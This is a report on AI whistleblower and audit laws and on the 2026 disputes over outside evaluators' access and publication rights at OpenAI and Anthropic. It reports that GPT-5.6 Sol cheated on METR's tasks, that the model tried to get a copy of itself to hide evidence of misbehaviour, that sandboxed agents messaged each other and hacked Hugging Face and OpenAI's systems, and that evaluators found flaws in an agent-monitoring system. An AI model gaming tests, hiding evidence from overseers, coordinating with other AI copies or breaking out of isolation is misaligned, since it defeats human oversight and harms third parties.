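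Two other parts of the bill would cause problems for evaluators. The first is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues know of no other federal whistleblower law that contains it, and they warn that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. Outside testers often don't know how the company responded. OpenAI's staff, for example, told Labenz that the company's plans for controlling the model were outside his programme's scope. The second is that the only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, so reporting that a developer lied about its tests in breach of SB 53 would not by itself qualify.

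The remedies fit outside reviewers badly too. Double back pay doesn't help a nonprofit researcher whom the developer never paid. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting outside reviewers go straight to federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department doesn't suit their case, and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. Their amendments also include a gag-clause ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

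Ganz and Koch also raise the problem of what lawyers call "duty speech", which especially affects evaluators. Some courts give less protection to people who raise concerns as part of their normal work. An evaluator's job is to find and report faults, so a developer could argue that her warning was just part of the work it had commissioned. Ganz and Koch recommend that any AI law explicitly protect such reports and name third-party assessors and their employees, much as California's July draft did.

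The campaigners disagree about whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, in a guide published the same month, call such protection unprecedented in the United States and advise against it, although both also worked on the proposed amendments. An American statute modeled on the Directive would probably meet more opposition in Congress over protecting public disclosure than over covering contractors.

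The table compares SB 53, the EU rules and the federal bill as introduced.

| Question | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor's employee, against the developer | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Evaluating organisation | No | Yes, if connected through work with a person who reports | No |
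| Former reviewer | No express protection | Yes | Former employees; outside evaluators' staff probably not |
| What may be reported | Danger from a defined catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Internal channels, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people inside the company |
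| Contrary NDAs | Prohibited for covered employees | No liability for a necessary disclosure; rights cannot be waived | Unenforceable against a protected report |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law; presumption of retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | For AI Act breaches, since August 2, 2026 | No |

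## The first AI audit laws, 2026

The audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 cover reviews of AI developers, including who may carry them out and who receives the results, while whistleblower laws protect people who report a developer. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will register AI auditors and officially recognize expert ones, but it does not require developers to hire them. None of these laws requires anyone to announce that an auditor has left or explain why, although US listed companies must announce such departures on Form 8-K.

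### Whom Illinois will audit, and who does the auditing

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require independent audits.

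The audit rules are in section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that meets the computing threshold used in California's SB 53 and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

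The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore probably qualify by working with specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting services to the developer can audit it.

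The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor examines whether the company did what it promised rather than whether its models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

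### What the auditor sees, and who reads the report

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules. It can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, forbid note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

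The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

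State officials can ask for access to the audit report, but the developer may redact that version too. Yet the Act exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold. Legislators evidently thought officials might receive these documents, but they created no procedure for it.

METR told the public whether the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report mattered. The Illinois Act does not require anyone to do this for an audit report. The developer redacts the report after the auditor delivers it, and the auditor, who has seen the unredacted material, does not have to comment on the redactions.

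### When an Illinois auditor leaves early

The Act does not require notice of a change of auditor or a reason for a dismissal, and it does not require the auditor to report anything directly to the state. The 30-day period for publication starts when the developer receives the auditor's report, so there is nothing to publish if the auditor leaves before delivering one.

Suppose an auditor finds in May 2028 that a developer released a model without an assessment it had promised in its framework. The developer disputes the finding and ends the contract in June, before the auditor has delivered its report. In September the developer hires a second firm, which accepts its reading of the framework and in December signs a report concluding that it substantially complied. The developer publishes that report and appears to have met its obligation for the year. The Act does not require the developer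 or either firm to mention the first audit.

The second firm might find out anyway. Auditors under the Act must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in finance require a new auditor to question the previous one. But accountants wrote that rule for audits of accounts, and it is unclear whether it applies to an audit of AI safety practices.

The first auditor would take a legal risk by warning the state. The Act allows the developer to demand confidentiality and makes no exception for talking to the Attorney General. Its worker protections use California's definition of a "covered employee", so it is just as doubtful that they cover an auditor's staff. Illinois will have a public form for reporting critical safety incidents, but a skipped assessment isn't such an incident. If the developer had forbidden the auditor to take notes, the auditor would also have little evidence.

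An auditor has some leverage before it leaves, because the developer needs a signed report. If a developer fails to have an audit done, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The company may worry more about the embarrassment of having no audit to publish, though it can avoid that by finding a replacement auditor in time.

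Illinois officials may be able to require limited notice of an auditor's departure without a new law. From January 1, 2027, each large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the Agency", and must renew it after any material change. The Act lists details such as the company's owners and contacts, but not its auditor. If the agency added the auditor's name to the form, a developer that changed auditors would arguably have to renew its statement. A developer could object that the agency has no power to add to the Act's list, and even a valid requirement would reveal only that the auditor had changed, not why.

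### California's register of auditors

Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law in September 2026. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The 2025 draft covered only audits that a state statute required, and SB 53 does not require any. The final text probably covers a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not a test of whether a model can help someone make a poison. Many of today's evaluators may therefore never have to register.

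Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give the client a signed report on the scope, results and limits of the audit, including any "material gaps" in the evidence or access available to the auditor. This would be a useful record if a developer had withheld documents, but the auditor gives the report only to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it. In Illinois the developer must publish a redacted report, but the auditor does not have to list what it was unable to see.

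The auditor must keep what it gave the client, and the documents that support its results, for at least 10 years. Those records could help an auditor defend its conclusions long after its contract ends. But an auditor that leaves before reaching any results may not have to keep its papers, since the rule covers supporting documents only if they are needed "to demonstrate the basis of the results".

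AB 1405 also requires the agency to create an online channel where anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for 10 years afterwards. It may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

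An auditing firm may not stop its employees from using this channel or going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they have reasonable cause to believe the firm is breaking AB 1405. It also may not punish them for doing so. But these protections cover only reports about the auditing firm, and they bind only that firm.

When a developer presses its auditor to delete a finding, AB 1405 protects the auditor's staff better if the firm gives in than if it resists. A firm that gives in has probably broken its duty to exercise impartial judgment, so an employee who objects can report the firm, and her report would also reveal what the developer had asked for. If the firm refuses and loses the contract, it has done nothing wrong, so its employees have no misconduct to report.

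### What changed between the 2025 draft and the final law

Under the 2025 draft, an auditor could have disclosed confidential information about a client only with the client's written permission or in listed circumstances. These included answering a subpoena, responding to a regulator's official inquiry, defending itself in a case the client had brought, and making a disclosure that state or federal law specifically permitted. An auditor that took confidential information to a regulator without being asked would therefore usually have broken the law.

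Legislators removed the draft's ban on departing auditors volunteering what they know, along with its explicit permission to answer official inquiries. An auditor's contract may still contain a similar ban, which AB 1405 does not override. The change probably helps departing auditors slightly, except for licensed accountants, who still owe their clients confidentiality under their profession's own rules.

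The legislature also loosened the rules on changing jobs. The draft barred auditors from accepting a job with a client until 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job, but only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterward has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

Registered auditors must tell the agency within 90 days about any change that makes their published information materially inaccurate. That information includes the firm's name, certifications and standards but not its clients, so the register will not show when a developer and its auditor stop working together.

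### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 covers a narrower group: auditors that the Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. The bill calls them independent verification organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in a press release that it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel. The scheme is voluntary, and according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final text expressly avoids requiring any developer to hire one of these organisations.

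The agency must publish its criteria for designating organisations, and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, by January 1, 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can work independently of the company it assesses and free from that company's control. An organisation may accept normal market fees but not fees that depend on the result. The Act mentions "contractual safeguards" as one way to protect independence, so the agency could perhaps ask for contracts that limit a developer's power to dismiss the organisation over a finding, though the Act does not require it to.

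Each designated organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, including any changes to its funding relevant to its independence. If an organisation loses a developer that paid a large share of its income, it might have to disclose that change. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to requiring a departure notice, but the disclosure could come a year late, and the organisation would not have to explain what had happened.

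Earlier drafts offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. In one, a developer could use its model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A draft described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would also have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law leaves that work to an existing agency.

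The weaker incentive may be better for auditors' independence. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit, a developer would have more reason to replace an auditor that refused to grant one. But with so little to gain, developers may not hire these organisations at all.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to the developers' own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

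The code also commits developers to giving independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and to not retaliating against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing findings. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. These commitments by developers come closer to protecting an evaluation organisation than anything in the Illinois or California audit laws. But the code does not require notice when an engagement ends, and a developer that stopped working with a critical evaluator could say it had merely chosen another.

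In the United States, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the one-page document is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies commit to four layers of control:

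- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

None of the four layers covers an auditor's dismissal or resignation. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

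The board committee could still help an outside reviewer. Nathan Labenz lost his place on OpenAI's red team for going to a director, but under the accord an evaluator's report to directors would be routine. US law gives the audit committees of listed companies the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not give the board committee that power. Managers who disliked a finding could therefore end the contract without telling the directors until afterwards.

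The accord's signers accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's task force has also met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor.

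A developer can satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The accord in its present form would probably not qualify.

### Will the audits find anything?

Most earlier AI laws rely on developers to assess and describe their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. National Law Review defends independent verification, arguing that managers should not be the only ones judging whether their own controls work. It adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while an independent assessor can keep up with the technology.

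METR's questions during a voluntary review led Anthropic to correct its 2025 sabotage report, which is some evidence that outside questions bring errors to light. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, will have a legal right to the material it needs, and the developer it audits will have to publish the findings in some form. A company that expects an auditor to compare its framework with its records may also correct problems before the audit starts.

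The main concern is that developers hire their own auditors. Listed companies also hire theirs, but through audit committees, which Illinois does not require. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), discussing a different proposal, suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The institute also warns that the federal testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release. The centre has a small budget and a rapid turnover of directors, so it may not be ready to do that.

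Few private firms are qualified to audit AI developers, and they depend on the same few developers for work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors might bring it business. The same interest may lie behind Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), in which a working auditor calls for rules to accompany the accord, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The worry is still reasonable, because strict auditors will lose work if developers can replace them with cheaper, more lenient ones without telling anyone.

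Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard yet exists for auditing the safety of frontier models. California requires registered auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Its criteria for expert organisations are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, and the state's register of auditors may not open until a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to settle many questions with the clients who pay them, such as how much evidence is enough and which deviations are material.

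Until auditing standards are settled, a developer and its auditor can disagree in good faith. The developer may dismiss an audit firm because the firm misunderstood how a model works, or because it found problems the developer didn't want found. Outsiders could begin to tell these cases apart if both sides had to explain why the audit ended.

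## The dispute over what evaluators may publish, 2026

The Illinois audit rights do not begin until 2028, so in 2026 evaluators had only their contracts to rely on. A public dispute over those contracts arose as METR and other evaluators gained deeper access to AI developers, and the developers tried to keep control of what the evaluators published. In October OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

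### What OpenAI could have blocked in June

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on June 26. The terms were much the same as for METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but at least some of its conclusions relied on what OpenAI had told it in confidence.

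METR usually estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research.

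METR was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch a dangerously misaligned model, because OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and reported them to METR. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the incidents had instead alarmed METR, and OpenAI had kept them confidential, the company could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

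METR repeated its warning that the work was not formal oversight. It still called the work an excellent step forward and supported testing methods of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. That is a good argument for a first trial, but METR had already evaluated at least three OpenAI models on similar terms.

Anthropic had already allowed more scrutiny of its redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the company's unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, much as it had with the 2025 pilot report.

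### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

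OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms. On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether the hacking exercises themselves had contributed to the behaviour.

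The agreement excluded many other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they analysed them using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

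OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish an outline of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides negotiated wording to describe the redactions. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. In its review, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the model behind about 95% of the agents.

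The missing context about training is probably the most serious loss. OpenAI said the model was for research and not intended for production, but readers would need to know how the company had trained it to judge whether a commercial model might behave the same way. The agreed questions did not cover training either, so the investigators could not provide that context themselves.

Wijk and colleagues also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In June METR had said that OpenAI's review did not affect its tone. Changing a report's emphasis can change what readers take from it even if its conclusions stay the same, and readers will not learn of such a change from a statement about redactions.

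The investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Worry about losing access can affect a report even if the developer threatens no one. Nathan Labenz had kept a finding to himself partly to protect his relationship with OpenAI, whereas these investigators were also worried about access for evaluators in general.

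OpenAI gave the investigators more time than the agreement required. They had planned to spend two days at the company, but it invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company gave them a much fuller set on the third visit. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was an agent's name and not a stage in a project. If their access had ended after two days, they could have published the wrong meaning and had no way to discover the mistake.

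### A second agreement in the same weeks

METR and Redwood each had another researcher inside OpenAI that summer, and from July 21 to August 11 the two tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms, which became public on October 22. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions, although they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

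OpenAI therefore had two agreements with the same nonprofits in overlapping weeks. Readers of the Hugging Face report, unlike readers of the monitoring summary, learned whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Secrecy was easier to justify for the monitoring system, since a detailed account of its weaknesses could help someone evade it, but noting that a passage was missing would not reveal a weakness.

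### Pledges of independence and the talks behind them

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also expand evaluators' access, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Developers could still protect sensitive information, and most of the later argument was about how much that exception covered.

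On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

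The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to their rivals. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both ideas would protect secrets but could make reviews less independent. An engineer may say less in front of a colleague sent to watch, and an evaluator that can work for only one developer has more to lose if that developer drops it. METR later had people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so neither company seems to have imposed such a ban on METR as a whole.

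Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

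OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic confirmed part of the story by admitting that it wanted to approve the work of new firms. OpenAI's reply contradicted the story more directly, but how much freedom it offered evaluators depends on what counts as confidential. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 defined confidential information to include the tester's own work product. If the new contracts used that definition, a right to redact confidential information could cover almost any finding. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

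A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A developer that redacts such information may believe it is protecting a trade secret, while the evaluator thinks the developer is hiding a danger. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, warned that without agreed standards, developers' control over access gives them leverage over reports. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings.

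### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced the terms on which METR was working inside the company. It also described a three-tier system for evaluators that it was still developing. The table is based on Reuters' account of the system.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrow investigations | More information than the first tier | Close to an employee's |
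| Anthropic's approval to publish | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides on approval | Anthropic may redact; the evaluator may challenge this publicly | Similar to the second tier |
| Named evaluator | SecureBio | None | METR |

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, and METR could publicly question these without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the redactions would cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These terms gave METR much more freedom to publish than its June contract with OpenAI, which allowed OpenAI to block a conclusion.

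But customer data, privileged information and model architecture are also off limits to METR's staff. In 2025 METR could tell the public that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable because it had read the redacted passages. It cannot make the same judgment about architectural details it has never seen. Some new architectures could let models reason for longer while writing down less of that reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. If Anthropic built such a model, METR might notice that the model's chain of thought had become less informative but be unable to examine the architecture that caused the change.

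In the first tier, the developer still approves the text, as under the older arrangement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting new evaluators with fewer rights may be sensible, especially in a field where a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon. However, SecureBio knows that Anthropic, whose chapter it is criticising, will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

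METR's later report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed how much a company can remove from a report even when the evaluator publishes its conclusions. The main result, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

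METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had removed the analysis of several bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore could not check METR's reasoning on one of the main questions. An analysis of what holds back a company's research would be useful to its competitors. It is not obviously customer data, privileged information or architecture, though the phrase "areas such as" leaves room for other categories. METR had also begun the investigation months before the October terms, so they may not have governed all of it.

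### OpenAI's agreements in November

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, "responsible disclosure periods", conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and dispute resolution. In computer security, a responsible disclosure period gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. The delay protects the public if the company uses it to make repairs, but it can also postpone a warning about a model already in use.

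ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the assessors, Goodfire, will analyse models during training and publish what it finds, but that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

In its October reply to Reuters, OpenAI had promised that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic went further by letting METR dispute a redaction publicly. Under OpenAI's promise alone, an evaluator could tell readers that something was missing but might not be free to argue that the company was wrong to remove it. The promise was still an improvement on the summer's monitoring pilot.

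Critics of the November agreements worried more about access. In September, Altman had spoken of "employee-like access" for evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI said no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

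Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but he also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is much easier to meet because it calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, not for employee-like access.

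### Terms for ending an arrangement

Reuters' account of Anthropic's tiers does not mention how either side may end an arrangement or whether an evaluator may take a finding to a regulator. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's agreements cover these points. OpenAI has a procedure for resolving disputes, but this does not necessarily prevent a developer from ending the work or declining to renew it.

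A right to publish could partly replace a right to report, since regulators can read public reports. But they would see only the redacted version, and the developer may have removed the passages they need to investigate a danger.

Whether an evaluator can publish may also depend on when its access ends. Suppose METR finds a serious problem at Anthropic in March, and the company closes its accounts in April before METR has finished writing. If the publication right continues after access ends, METR can publish what it has, though it can no longer check its evidence or question staff. If the right ends with the access, Anthropic could prevent publication by closing the accounts, without vetoing a finding. It is unclear from the public description of the terms whether the right would continue.

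### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025 they had co-written a paper calling for developers to preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he also took part. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

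The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes disagreements inside the company that summer. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. In August Balesni and others proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive and that, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he shared a version without company secrets.

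The dismissals followed within weeks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the dismissals, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives the dates of the public exchange that followed:

- **September 1:** The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning.
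- **Later in September:** OpenAI began an internal investigation into the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.
- **October 1:** OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in simultaneous meetings, and The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals.
- **October 8:** The researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.
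- **October 9:** OpenAI defended its decision in a public statement.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In its statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it generally kept employment matters private, and it did not identify the information or describe what each researcher had done.

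The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said the company gave a different reason for firing her, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She admitted opening one sensitive email by mistake and said she reported it immediately. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

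OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their contact with evaluators was only part of the company's case.

Part of the dispute is about the messaging app Signal. Korbak used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to communicate with Greenblatt, and some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The setting protects messages if someone steals a phone, but it makes it harder for an employee to prove later that a conversation was harmless.

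Nobody has publicly established what confidential information, if any, the researchers shared. All three deny sharing any outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. Nobody has proven that OpenAI wanted to punish the three for their views on safety. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons for withholding a good explanation.

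In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That dispute helps explain the scepticism by making the new accusation of a pretext easier to believe, but it does not prove the accusation.

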